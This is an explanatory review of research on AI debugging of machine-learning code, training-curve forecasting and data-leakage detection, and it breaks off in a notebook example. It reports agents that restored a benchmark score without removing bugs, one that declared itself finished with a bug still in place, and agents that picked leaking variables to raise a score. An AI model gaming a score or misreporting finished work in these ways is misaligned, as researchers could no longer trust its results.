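Wu and colleagues tested ten existing models and four versions of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, that they had trained for debugging. Each model had one attempt per repository. The hardest tier, which they call "50 Bugs", has 23 to 60 bugs in each repository, and the repositories are about twice as large. This table covers seven of the 14 models, with all values in percent:

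| Model | Full repair, 1 bug | Full repair, 5 bugs | Full repair, 10 bugs | Full repair, "50" bugs | Single bugs fixed, 10-bug tier | Metric recovery, 10-bug tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5 | 31.8 | 13.6 | 9.1 | 80.9 | 92.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.9 | 27.3 | 31.8 | 0 | 84.1 | 86.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 77.3 | 18.2 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 38.6 | 53.7 |
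| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, best trained version | 72.7 | 22.7 | 18.2 | 0 | 80.9 | 81.1 |

The rate of full repair drops steeply because a solver has to fix every bug. Opus 5.5 fixed 80.9% of the bugs in the ten-bug tier. If its successes were independent, it would fully repair $0.809^{10}$, or 12%, of repositories, close to the actual 13.6%. At its one-bug rate of 95.5%, the same calculation gives about 63%. A moderate decline in the chance of fixing each bug therefore causes a very large decline in the chance of fixing them all. In the hardest tier, Sonnet 5.5 fixed 86.3% of the bugs but fully repaired no repositories.

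The number that matters depends on how the agent is used. An agent that finds eight bugs out of ten is a good help to a programmer, but it isn't enough for a researcher who needs to trust a result if either of the two missed bugs could change that result.

Each tier has only 22 tasks, so one repository changes a score by 4.5 percentage points. In the ten-bug tier, Sonnet 5.5 leads Opus 5.5 by seven repositories to three. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The trained Qwen model leads Opus 5.5 by a single repository. The decline from one bug to ten is much too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the top models within a tier could easily be due to chance.

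Wu and colleagues did not test several of the strongest models of late 2026, including Claude Fable, Gemini 4 and all of OpenAI's models. They also ran the Claude models without extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts, so the Claude scores may well be too low.

The lowest scores are harder to interpret. In the one-bug tier, two Gemini models (3.8 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite) and two older Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) recovered a third of the score or less on average, while the untrained Qwen3.5-9B recovered 62%. Only these four ran with larger limits on how much text they could read and write. Sonnet 4.6 is unlikely to be a worse debugger than a small open model, so something in the setup may have lowered these four models' scores.

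The gains from training are more informative. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on bugs planted in 200 other repositories, first on records of successful repairs and then by rewarding its own attempts. Its full repair rate in the one-bug tier rose from 13.6% to 72.7%. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the bug injector's patterns, since it often adds a comment justifying the bad line. But the model also improved from 24.3% to 33.0% on SWE-bench Lite, which uses real problem reports from ordinary software, so it must have learned something more general. The order of training also mattered. A version trained only on easy repositories fully repaired none in the five-bug and ten-bug tiers.

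### Why a restored score does not mean the bugs are gone

Opus 5.5 recovered 92.2% of the metric in the ten-bug tier but fully repaired only 13.6% of the repositories. Part of this gap comes from the definition of recovery. For scores where higher is better, it is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score after repair}}{\text{score of the clean program}}.$$

If the clean program scores 0.95 and the buggy one 0.80, an agent that changes nothing already has a recovery of 84%. An agent that raises the score to 0.92 has a recovery of 97%, though it has reversed only 80% of the drop the bugs caused.

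The gap between restoring the score and fixing the bugs remains even if only near-complete recovery counts. Opus 5.5 brought the score back to at least 99% of the clean level in 14 of the 22 ten-bug repositories, but it fully repaired only three of those 14. The other 11 still had bugs. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a set of 190 repositories with about ten changed blocks of code each. Claude Opus 5 restored the score in 69% of its runs and dealt with the verified bugs in 53%.

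This can happen because the clean programs are decent but far from optimal. On average, their predictions would land near the middle of the Kaggle leaderboard. Suppose a program with 90% accuracy gets two bugs, one that lowers accuracy by three points and another that lowers it by one. An agent fixes the larger bug, which brings accuracy from 86% to 89%, and then trains the network for longer and gains another 1.5 points. The program now scores 90.5%, better than the original, even though one bug remains. In the ten-bug tier, Opus 5.5's repaired programs outranked the clean ones on 10 of the 22 tasks.

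The 1% tolerance also lets small bugs through. For example, a bug that lowers accuracy from 90% to 89.5% leaves recovery at 99.4%. A solver that knows the target score also has little reason to keep looking for bugs once it reaches it.

If the goal is accurate predictions, a leftover bug that doesn't lower overall accuracy may not matter. In research it often does, because researchers are making a claim about why the score is high. In the X-ray experiment from the first section, a bug kept the new layer from training. An agent could make up for the lost accuracy by training the rest of the network for longer, and the team would then wrongly credit the layer for the good score.

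Requiring full repair is arguably too strict, because some of the planted bugs look more like poor tuning than mistakes. Two of the ten bugs in the author-identification program are a vocabulary limited to the 3,000 most frequent words and a smoothing constant raised from 0.2 to 5.0. Both make the program worse, but a programmer could have intended either one. An agent that leaves the vocabulary alone and improves something else has not clearly failed.

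The data offer some support for the objection. A language model rated how plausible each bug was as an honest mistake, and all ten models that Wu and colleagues audited bug by bug did worst on the most plausible bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of those, compared with 27% to 28% of the less plausible ones. Many of the most plausible bugs are reasonable-looking choices that happen to hurt performance on one dataset, such as discarding too many of the negative examples. Reading the code may not reveal them because the logic is sound, so the agent has to suspect the choice and run an experiment.

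Researchers often make bad choices of this kind, though, and a badly tuned baseline can produce a false claim as easily as a coding error can. The full repair rate is probably too harsh a measure of whether the code is correct, but it seems about right for measuring whether an agent notices everything that could distort a result.

### Silent bugs and the missing signal

One of BuggyMLE's silent bugs, which harm only the test predictions, shifted the label index by one. The validation score stayed at 0.953 while the test score fell to 0.017.

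A bug like this can arise in a program that sorts photographs by dog breed and numbers the breeds, say 0 for beagle, 1 for boxer and 2 for collie. During validation, the program compares the predicted number with the correct number, so a prediction of 1 for a photograph of a boxer counts as correct. To write the file of test predictions, the program turns the numbers back into names. If it looks them up one place too far along the list, every 1 becomes "collie", and nearly all of the submitted answers are wrong even though the network is very accurate.

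All ten audited models resolved silent bugs substantially less often than visible ones. With most bugs, the solver can run the program, see a bad number, change something and run it again. A silent bug produces a number that looks fine from the start, and the solver can't see the test score because it has no test labels. It has to read the code that writes the predictions, or open the output file and check whether the answers make sense.

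In a repository for detecting insulting comments, the only bug added random noise to the test predictions. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B measured a validation score of 0.804, compared it with the expected 0.809, and attributed the small difference to the bug. It spent 43 turns adjusting how the program processes words, never opened the file that writes the predictions, and said it was finished. After training, the same model read that file, removed the noise, and finished in 12 turns.

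Bugs in the output stage were the hardest for most models. Qwen3.5-9B fixed 4% of them before training and 83% after, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 76% for Opus 5.5. A model of that size is unlikely to understand code better than Opus 5.5, so training probably taught it to check the output code even when the validation score gives no reason to. This is encouraging because a habit of checking is easier to teach than a deeper understanding of code.

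### Bugs that delayed OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI has also tested models on real problems rather than planted ones. In OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a model had to explain what had gone wrong in cases that had delayed the company's own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) dropped the test after a review found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also omits it.

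The scores in earlier system cards are therefore a poor guide to debugging ability. Along with the models' real failures, they count questions that no model could have answered, and OpenAI's explanation does not include the number of these questions.

The replacement is the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which uses 41 real bugs from experiments at OpenAI. Experienced researchers needed hours to days to solve each one. The evaluation also includes six auditing tasks, in which the model being tested must rediscover misbehaviour in a trained model, or a faulty training environment, without being told what to look for.

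GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 out of 41. With so few bugs, the statistical uncertainty range is about 63% to 88%. OpenAI describes the score as a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which had improved on GPT-5.5. The score is still below the level that OpenAI treats as indicating "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a category in its safety framework.

This is stronger evidence about real research than BuggyMLE provides, because nobody designed the bugs. An agent that solves three quarters of problems that took experts hours or days would be very useful. But researchers had already noticed and solved all 41 bugs, so the set leaves out bugs that nobody caught, which are the most dangerous to a published result. The task also reveals that there is something to find, and the score doesn't measure false alarms. Outsiders can't inspect the bugs or the grading.

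The published scores don't show whether models that do well on planted bugs also do well on these, because BuggyMLE includes no OpenAI models and OpenAI reports this evaluation only for its own models.

### Tracing silent errors in language model inference

A silent error is easier to trace when a second program does the same job correctly. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Ekka, that uses this idea to look for errors in inference, which means running a finished language model to produce answers. Companies run models with serving frameworks such as vLLM and SGLang, which reorganise the model's calculations to make them faster. A mistake in the reorganisation can make the answers worse without an error message.

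One such mistake in vLLM lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a common-sense benchmark by nearly 30%. Asked to add up the cost of a sandwich order, the model answered $29 on the standard code and $100 on vLLM. Some layers of Gemma 3 should use only a limited window of recent text, but vLLM applied that limit to all of them. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the mistake.

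Ekka compares the faulty framework with a slower, trusted program, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library. It runs the same prompts through both and records the output of each network component. Matching the components is difficult because fast frameworks merge and rename them. For example, vLLM does in one step what Transformers does in three. A language model therefore reads both sets of code, matches the components, and writes short programs that bring their outputs into the same shape. Automatic checks send invalid matches back for another attempt.

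Two correct programs will still differ slightly, because inference normally uses rounded numbers. Ekka allows for this by comparing the framework's error with the error that rounding alone causes:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}.$$

Here $X_T$ is the suspect framework's output, $X_R$ is the trusted program's output with rounded numbers, and $Y_R$ is the trusted program's output at full precision. The bars stand for the overall size of a difference, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A correct component has a ratio near 1, and Ekka treats ratios above 1.5 as suspicious.

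Suppose the ratios for seven successive components are 0.9, 1.1, 6.0, 1.0, 17, 15 and 18. The 6.0 is probably a mistake in matching the outputs, since the next ratio is back to normal. A real bug passes bad numbers on to every later component, so the ratios stay high from that point on. Ekka would identify the fifth component as the source of the bug.

Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 real errors from vLLM and SGLang. It named the right component in 80% of single attempts, and in at least one of five attempts for 88% of the errors. Each attempt could list three suspects, which makes the test somewhat lenient. Gu and colleagues call this diagnosis, but naming a component is closer to localization. Ekka does not repair the bug.

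For comparison, Gu and colleagues tested two general-purpose coding agents on nine of the errors, giving them the original bug report, the code and a script that reproduced the problem.

| Underlying model | Ekka | Mini-SWE-Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 60% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 31% | 27% |

The weaker model with Ekka's procedure did slightly better than the stronger model without it. With only nine errors, that seven-point difference is weak evidence, but the gaps within each row are large. The general-purpose agents often searched irrelevant code, whereas Ekka had measurements that showed where the two programs diverged. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones might compare the programs without being told to.

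Gu and colleagues do not give a false positive rate for Ekka as a whole, but they measured the error ratio in components known to be correct. Across nine combinations of model and framework, at least 99% of correct components had ratios of 1.41 or less. The faulty components in the nine errors had ratios from 3.13 to 1,094. The ratio itself should therefore rarely cause false alarms, although mistakes in matching still can.

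A run costs about $30, much less than months of developers' time. Ekka also traced four errors that were still open, and the developers confirmed all four, though one is also among the 17 in the benchmark. Ekka works on errors in the model's own components and the low-level code that runs them, which make up about half of the resolved silent errors that Gu and colleagues studied. It is less suitable for errors that depend on the timing of simultaneous requests, because the two programs then have no stable difference to trace.

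Ekka also needs a trusted program, and a new machine learning method does not have one. A team could write a slow, simple version of its new layer and check that both versions give the same outputs. That would catch mistakes in the layer's arithmetic, but not mistakes the team made in both versions or a bad choice of data or baseline.

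## Can models tell from training curves that a run has gone wrong?

Models can do this only to a limited extent. The strongest language models forecast a loss curve about as well as the best curve-fitting program, but no method reliably predicts that a run will fail. This is partly because different mistakes can produce the same curve, and some serious mistakes leave it looking normal. Researchers still look at the curve first because every run has one, including runs of new methods that may lack the trusted program Ekka needs.

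### What makes a curve look abnormal

A loss that climbs and keeps climbing has *diverged*. The usual cause is a learning rate that is too high, so that each update overshoots. In the simplest case, a network has one parameter $w$ and a loss of $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope (or gradient) at $w$ is $hw$, so an update with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta h w = (1 - \eta h)\,w.$$

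With curvature $h = 10$ and a learning rate of 0.19, each update multiplies $w$ by −0.9, so the loss shrinks. At 0.21 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 updates the loss is almost 14,000 times its starting value. The loss shrinks only if the learning rate is below $2/h$, which is 0.2 here. In a real network the curvature differs between directions and changes during training, so a learning rate that works at first can become too high later.

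Language models can also become unstable through attention, the step that sets how much each word draws on the others. The network computes raw scores, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If a model gives two words attention scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27%. If the scores grow tenfold during training, the weights become 99.995% and 0.005%. Nearly all the attention then goes to one word, and a small change in the parameters can shift it abruptly to the other. The loss may look normal while the scores grow, then jump suddenly. Logging the largest score in each layer shows the growth before the loss jumps.

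Numerical overflow occurs when a number is too large for the format that stores it. The largest number the 16-bit format float16 can store is 65,504, so $e^{12}$, which is about 163,000, becomes infinity. Dividing infinity by infinity gives "not a number", and one such value in the loss can ruin every parameter at the next update. According to *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the developers of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, had repeated loss explosions with float16. They reduced the problem by switching to bfloat16, which has a wider range but less precision, and by clipping gradients (shrinking any that exceed a limit).

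Some runs recover from a sudden jump in the loss, called a spike, and others don't. Jiang and colleagues report that Meta's OPT-175B had 17 loss explosions. The effect of a disturbance can also depend heavily on the algorithm. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) briefly raised the learning rate while three algorithms were learning to control a simulated running robot. PPO collapsed and never recovered, while SAC and TD3 kept learning.

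### One shape, several causes

A plateau, where the loss stops falling, is especially ambiguous. Each of these causes can produce one:

| Cause | What a further measurement shows |
|---|---|
| The learning rate is still warming up from near zero | The loss starts to fall once the learning rate rises |
| The program updates the wrong parameters | The network's parameters are identical before and after an update |
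| A layer outputs only zeros | The layer's outputs and gradients are zero for every image |
| The labels do not match the images | The network can memorise 20 images but does no better than chance on new ones |
| The network is too small | A larger network reaches a lower loss |

A widening gap between training and validation loss usually means overfitting, where the network memorises the training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. But the gap can also appear because the validation code prepares images differently than the training code does, for example by scaling pixel values to another range. One can check by running some training images through the validation code. If their loss is much higher than it was in training, the validation code is probably at fault. If it stays low, overfitting is more likely, though the validation images may also differ in kind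 from the training images.

A spike in a training curve may come from an unusual batch of data, an unstable setting or a defective GPU. A team can reload the parameters saved before the spike and replay the same batches on another GPU. If the spike disappears, the original GPU may be defective. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes a system at ByteDance that uses such replays, because defective GPUs often pass general stress tests and fail only on particular training data. The system handled 40 incidents in production.

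### A loss that stops at 1.46

Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes. Its loss starts at 2.30 and flattens at 1.51, while accuracy climbs to 95%. The high loss suggests that the network is learning badly, which seems inconsistent with its high accuracy.

This happens because the program applies softmax twice. PyTorch's standard classification loss expects raw scores and applies softmax itself. If the network's last layer already applies softmax, the loss function treats the resulting probabilities as scores and applies softmax again, which brings them closer together.

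Let $p_j$ be the probability that the network gives to class $j$, and let $c$ be the correct class. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class after the second softmax:

$$L = -\ln\frac{e^{p_c}}{\sum_j e^{p_j}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{p_j - p_c}\Big).$$

All the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so $p_j - p_c$ is never below −1. Each of the nine terms in the last sum is therefore at least $1/e$, which gives

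$$L \ge \ln\Big(1 + \frac{9}{e}\Big) = -\ln\frac{e}{e+9} \approx 1.461.$$

The loss reaches this floor when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1. Without the extra softmax, the loss would then be zero.

Accuracy can still rise because softmax doesn't change which class ranks highest. If the network is completely confident and wrong, the loss is 2.461, one more than the floor of 1.461. A network that is always completely confident and is right 95% of the time therefore has an average loss of 1.461 + 0.05, or 1.51, as in the example.

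Enlarging the network or changing the learning rate, as someone who looks only at the loss might do, would not remove the floor. A better test is to train on ten images until the network has memorised them. A correct program should bring the loss close to zero, but this one stops at 1.461. Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, also creates a floor, but at its common setting of 0.1 the floor for ten classes is about 0.50. Printing the network's outputs confirms the cause, because they add up to one for every image when they should be raw scores. The fix is to delete the last softmax layer.

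The lowest possible loss depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the loss starts at 6.91 and can't fall below 5.91, so the curve looks even more like that of a network that has hardly learned.

### Rules learned from healthy runs

An automatic monitor can check things that the loss curve doesn't show. In 2022, *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* introduced TheDeepChecker, whose checks come from a catalogue of known training problems. TrainCheck, built by Jiang and colleagues, instead infers its rules from programs that work.

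TrainCheck records the function calls and parameter changes in healthy runs, such as PyTorch's official examples. It then generates candidate rules from a few templates, such as "these two values stay equal" or "this call always changes the parameters". Many candidate rules hold only some of the time, so TrainCheck searches for a condition that separates the cases where a rule held from those where it failed, and discards the rule if it finds none. During a new run, it checks the remaining rules wherever their conditions apply.

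BLOOM's training run used 384 GPUs for three and a half months. It split most layers across GPUs, so different GPUs held different parameters, but each GPU kept its own copy of some small layers. A bug in the optimizer, the code that updates the parameters, clipped the gradients of these small layers on only the first GPU, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked healthy, and the developers took 10 days to notice. TrainCheck inferred from a run on two GPUs that parameters should match across GPUs unless the program has marked them as split. The condition matters because split parameters are supposed to differ. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug, TrainCheck flagged it one iteration after the faulty clipping began.

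In a test on 20 real silent errors, TrainCheck detected 18, each within one iteration of the error taking effect. Monitors of loss and accuracy together detected two, both in runs where the model had stopped learning entirely. Standard anomaly detectors also raised many alarms during normal training, for instance because the loss was falling fast. The comparison somewhat favors TrainCheck, because the errors people call silent are the ones least likely to affect a curve.

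TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause in 10 of the 18 cases and came close in the other eight. In a separate case, a user had moved a program to several GPUs and the model stopped learning. TrainCheck reported that the optimizer was not changing the model's parameters and that the program had computed no gradients for the optimizer to clear. Together, these findings suggested that the optimizer held different parameters from the ones the model was using.

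The two errors that TrainCheck missed were a miscount of training steps, which ended training early, and a corrupted saved model. It also does not look for poorly chosen settings, since a learning rate that is too high breaks no rule about how the program should behave.

### Comparing curves across model sizes

Poor settings may show up in the shape of the curve, if there is a reference to compare it with. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found a way to use smaller models as the reference. They divide each loss by the run's final loss and plot it against the fraction of training completed:

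$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(xT)}{L(T)},$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps and $x$ runs from 0 to 1. If a small model has a loss of 3.30 halfway through and 3.00 at the end, its normalized loss at halfway is 1.10. A larger model that goes from 2.75 to 2.50 has the same value.

The curves coincide, or "collapse", only if the models share the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, and the same value of

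$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta \lambda D}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of tokens per update, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay (which steadily shrinks the parameters) and $D$ the total number of training tokens. Roughly, $\tau$ is the fraction of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates.

Bergsma and colleagues used these conditions to train a family of models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. In the run with 1.8 billion parameters, a numerical problem made the normalized curve depart from the reference well before the raw loss began to rise. One run can't show how often such departures would be false alarms. A departure can also come from a different $\tau$, even if the code is correct. An unfinished run has no final loss, so the team has to estimate it, for example by choosing the value that best aligns the early part of the curve with the reference.

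### How well language models forecast training runs

Tea Leaves is the largest test of language models on training curves. It uses 682 real runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues collected for *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026). Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning account for 150 runs each, and the other 232 were posted by users on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A model is given the first 20% of a run, its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicts the curve at eight later points.

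The skill score compares the forecast with simply repeating the last observed value. If $e_i$ is the forecast's average error on run $i$ and $b_i$ is the error from repeating the last value, then for $n$ runs

$$S = 1 - \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e_i}{b_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast that only matches the baseline of repeating the last value has a skill of 0. If a model has a quarter of the baseline's error on one run and matches the baseline on another, the geometric mean of the error ratios is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 1} = 0.5$, and the skill is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. For the main results, Zhao and colleagues compute this mean within each source of runs and then take the geometric mean across sources.

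| | Loss curves (pretraining and fine-tuning) | Reinforcement learning curves | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

LC-PFN, a curve-fitting network given only the numbers, trails Claude Opus 5 on pretraining runs by a margin small enough to be due to chance. The language models have a clearer advantage in reinforcement learning, where most curves show the model's reward for its answers, which can fluctuate as much as it improves. About a third of Claude Opus 5's lead there comes from the description, settings and code. But a model that forecasts losses well may not forecast rewards well. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 on loss curves but −0.15 in reinforcement learning, worse than repeating the last value, because it kept predicting improvements that did not happen.

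Community runs are harder mainly because their logs are sparse and noisy. Even the best smooth curve, chosen in hindsight, fits these runs less closely than it fits the others. Zhao and colleagues reproduced 95% of that gap by thinning the other runs' logs to the same density and adding similar noise.

Adding the complete curves of three related runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%. Letting models run Python and search the literature helped little.

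#### Matching settings to curves

A model might extrapolate a curve without understanding what the settings do, so Zhao and colleagues also gave models two completed curves and two anonymized sets of settings from the same group of experiments. The models had to match the settings to the curves, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time. Of the nine models tested, the five strongest were right more than 80% of the time and three did no better than chance. This is decent evidence that the best models know how common settings affect a run. But when Zhao and colleagues used the same models' forecasts to match settings to curves, the result was close to chance, so the forecasts did not reflect this knowledge.

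In another experiment, they trained 72 small language models and froze the embeddings (the parameters that represent each word) in half of them at step 150, after the part of the curve that the forecasters could see. Given a description of the change, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. The result is weaker than it sounds because all 36 pairs test the same change under different seeds and settings. Predicting that freezing part of a network will hurt performance is also much easier than discovering a frozen layer that nobody has mentioned, as in the X-ray experiment from the first section.

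Forecasts can still save computing time. In a replay of ten groups of pretraining runs, GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run from each group to continue after 20% of training. On average, the gap between the chosen run's final loss and the best in its group was no more than 1% of the group's range of final losses. This took about a third less training in one source of runs, and 43% less in the other, than keeping enough of the current leaders to do as well. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, choosing by its forecasts was no better than keeping the current leaders.

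#### Warning of a failure

Zhao and colleagues then mixed 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the failure was 10% away, the language models scored between 61% and 67%.

A monitor has to decide when to stop a run as well as rank it. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, language models caught at most 36% of the failures, while a simpler program that used statistics of the curve caught 41%. Only a threshold on KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's outputs have moved from a reference model's, caught at least half. However, 38 of the 100 failures were defined using that same measure.

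These rates would be poor in practice. If 50 of 1,000 runs were going to fail, a monitor with 36% recall and a 20% false positive rate would catch 18 of them and stop 190 healthy runs.

Better signals may exist inside the network. Zhang and colleagues combined measurements such as gradient statistics and optimizer states, and found that the combined measurements drifted from normal before training collapsed. But they analyzed the collapses afterward, so their result does not show that a monitor could have warned of a collapse in time without also stopping many healthy runs.

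### Forecasting a curve and explaining it

A high skill score on Tea Leaves is weak evidence that a model can diagnose bugs, because forecasting a curve is different from naming the cause of an anomaly. A model could correctly predict that the ten-class loss will flatten near 1.5 without suspecting a second softmax. It could also know exactly what a faulty optimizer does and still misjudge the final loss.

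In *Deep4ge*, Jahan (2026) tested diagnosis more directly, though with simple statistical classifiers rather than language models. She planted mistakes in 59 small programs from Stack Overflow and recorded 14,227 training runs, 9,845 of them faulty. The records contain losses, accuracies and 26 other measurements, including gradients and layer outputs. The classifiers had to place each faulty run in one of seven categories, such as a wrong loss function or bad starting weights, and Jahan tested them only on programs absent from their training data.

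The best classifier had an average F1 score of 0.381 across the categories, compared with 0.141 for random guessing. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier did best on faults in the weights, scoring 0.70. It scored 0.00 on faults in activation functions, even though the median loss curve for those runs looked clearly abnormal. Only 312 runs had activation function faults, and a curve that is abnormal for one program may be normal for another, so faults are hard to recognise in an unfamiliar program.

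Telling faulty runs from correct ones was hard too. The best classifier had an F1 of 0.825, barely above the 0.818 from calling every run faulty. Jahan's other scores imply that it flagged about 96% of the faulty runs but also about 82% of the correct ones.

Neither Tea Leaves nor Deep4ge measures whether a language model can name the cause of an abnormal training curve. OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the test that OpenAI dropped, doesn't score this ability separately. Recordings like Jahan's could provide a test with known answers, but the test would need enough correct runs to measure false alarms. It should also let the model ask for another measurement, because even an expert can't always tell from a plateau alone whether the learning rate, the labels or the optimizer caused it.

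## Can models detect data leakage in an experiment?

Language models can recognise some data leakage by reading code or a paper, but there is little good evidence on how reliably they do it. In one of the few tests that measured false alarms, an older model given no examples did no better than guessing. Leakage is harder to suspect than most bugs because it makes results look better.

### Kinds of leakage

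| Kind | Example | What a checker needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing or feature selection before the split | Choosing the most predictive genes using all patients | The order of steps in the code |
| Duplicates, or one patient on both sides | Two X-rays of the same chest | The data, ideally with patient identifiers |
| Future information | Predicting an infection from a lab result that arrives the next day | When someone recorded each value |
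| A feature that stands in for the label | Predicting pneumonia from a prescription for pneumonia | Knowledge of the subject |
| Repeated tuning on the test set | Keeping the best of forty versions by test score | The history of runs |
| Test items in a pretrained model's training data | A coding problem whose solution is online | The training data, or the model's behaviour |

An agent told to maximise a score can easily introduce such leaks itself. *LeakBench* (2026) tested agents that build clinical prediction models. A simple program that repeatedly added the variable that most improved the validation score chose leaking variables. So did all four language models, whether or not the prompt stressed accuracy.

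### Random labels that look predictable

The statisticians Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman showed in a well-known demonstration how much damage one misplaced step can do. They generated 50 samples, split equally between two classes, and gave each sample 5,000 random measurements unrelated to its class. No classifier can have a true error rate below 50% on such data.

As many genetics studies do, they then picked the 100 measurements that correlated best with the class across all 50 samples, and built a classifier that gives each sample the class of its most similar training sample. They estimated the error with cross-validation, which divides the samples into parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the others. Over 50 simulations, the average estimated error was 3%.

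The cause is chance correlation. With $n$ samples, the correlation between a random measurement and the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{49}} \approx 0.14.$$

Among 5,000 measurements, the top 100 will therefore all have correlations with the class labels above roughly 0.29. The selection used the samples that cross-validation later holds out, so the correlations persist in those samples. In a random set of ten samples, Hastie and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.28, where a test on samples not used in the selection would give zero. Although each measurement separates the classes only slightly, a hundred together separate them almost perfectly.

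The fix is to repeat the selection inside each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training samples. The average correlation in the held-out samples then drops to about zero.

Some steps before the split are harmless, however. Hastie and colleagues allow a team to start by keeping the 1,000 measurements that vary most across all samples, because this doesn't use the labels. A checker that flags every step before the split would raise a false alarm here. They also describe a scientist who wrongly distrusted a sound use of cross-validation. The scientist argued that with 500 random measurements and only 20 samples, some measurement will separate the classes well across the whole dataset, so the cross-validation error must be low. In their simulation the error was about 50%, which is correct for random data, because the program chose the measurement afresh in each round.

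*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured how several leaks in tabular data affect AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. One leak was in target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the cases in it. If the average includes test cases, their labels leak into the features. This raised AUC by 9.79 points on a dataset about extramarital affairs but barely changed it on a dataset of wines, where the model was almost perfect without the leak. Selecting features using all the data added about five points on two small datasets, and duplicates added as much as 4.82. A high score is therefore a poor sign of leakage, and a leak is still a mistake in the method even if it barely changes the score.

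The same misplaced step can have different effects depending on how it is done. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) examined a popular dataset of telephone customers, a minority of whom leave. Many analysts balance the classes with SMOTE, which creates new minority cases by blending two similar real ones. If they do this before splitting the data, a blend can land in the test set while the customers it came from are in the training set. When the researchers kept the faulty order but gave the minority more weight instead of creating cases, the test scores were no longer inflated.

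### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected published reviews that had found leakage and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews and critiques. The 20 sources that report how many papers they examined together found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers (55%).

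This list can't be used to estimate how common leakage is in science as a whole, because it would leave out any review that found none. A single review of studies that predict court decisions also contributes 156 of the 648 papers, and Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly enough to include test sets drawn from the wrong population. But most papers have never had such a review, so *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the total a vast underestimate. It seems safe to conclude that leakage is common, though nobody knows the actual rate.

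Data leakage can also invalidate a paper's main finding. Kapoor and Narayanan reran four studies that claimed complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leaks. One study filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another used stand-ins for the outcome as features. After the leaks were corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

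### Tracing data through a notebook

A program can find some leaks by reading code without running it, which is called static analysis. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, built a detector for notebooks, the documents in which data scientists mix code with its results. It follows each piece of data from one variable to the next. Consider this version of the mistake in Hastie and colleagues' demonstration:

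```python
selector = SelectKBest(k=100)
X_best = selector.fit_transform(X, y)
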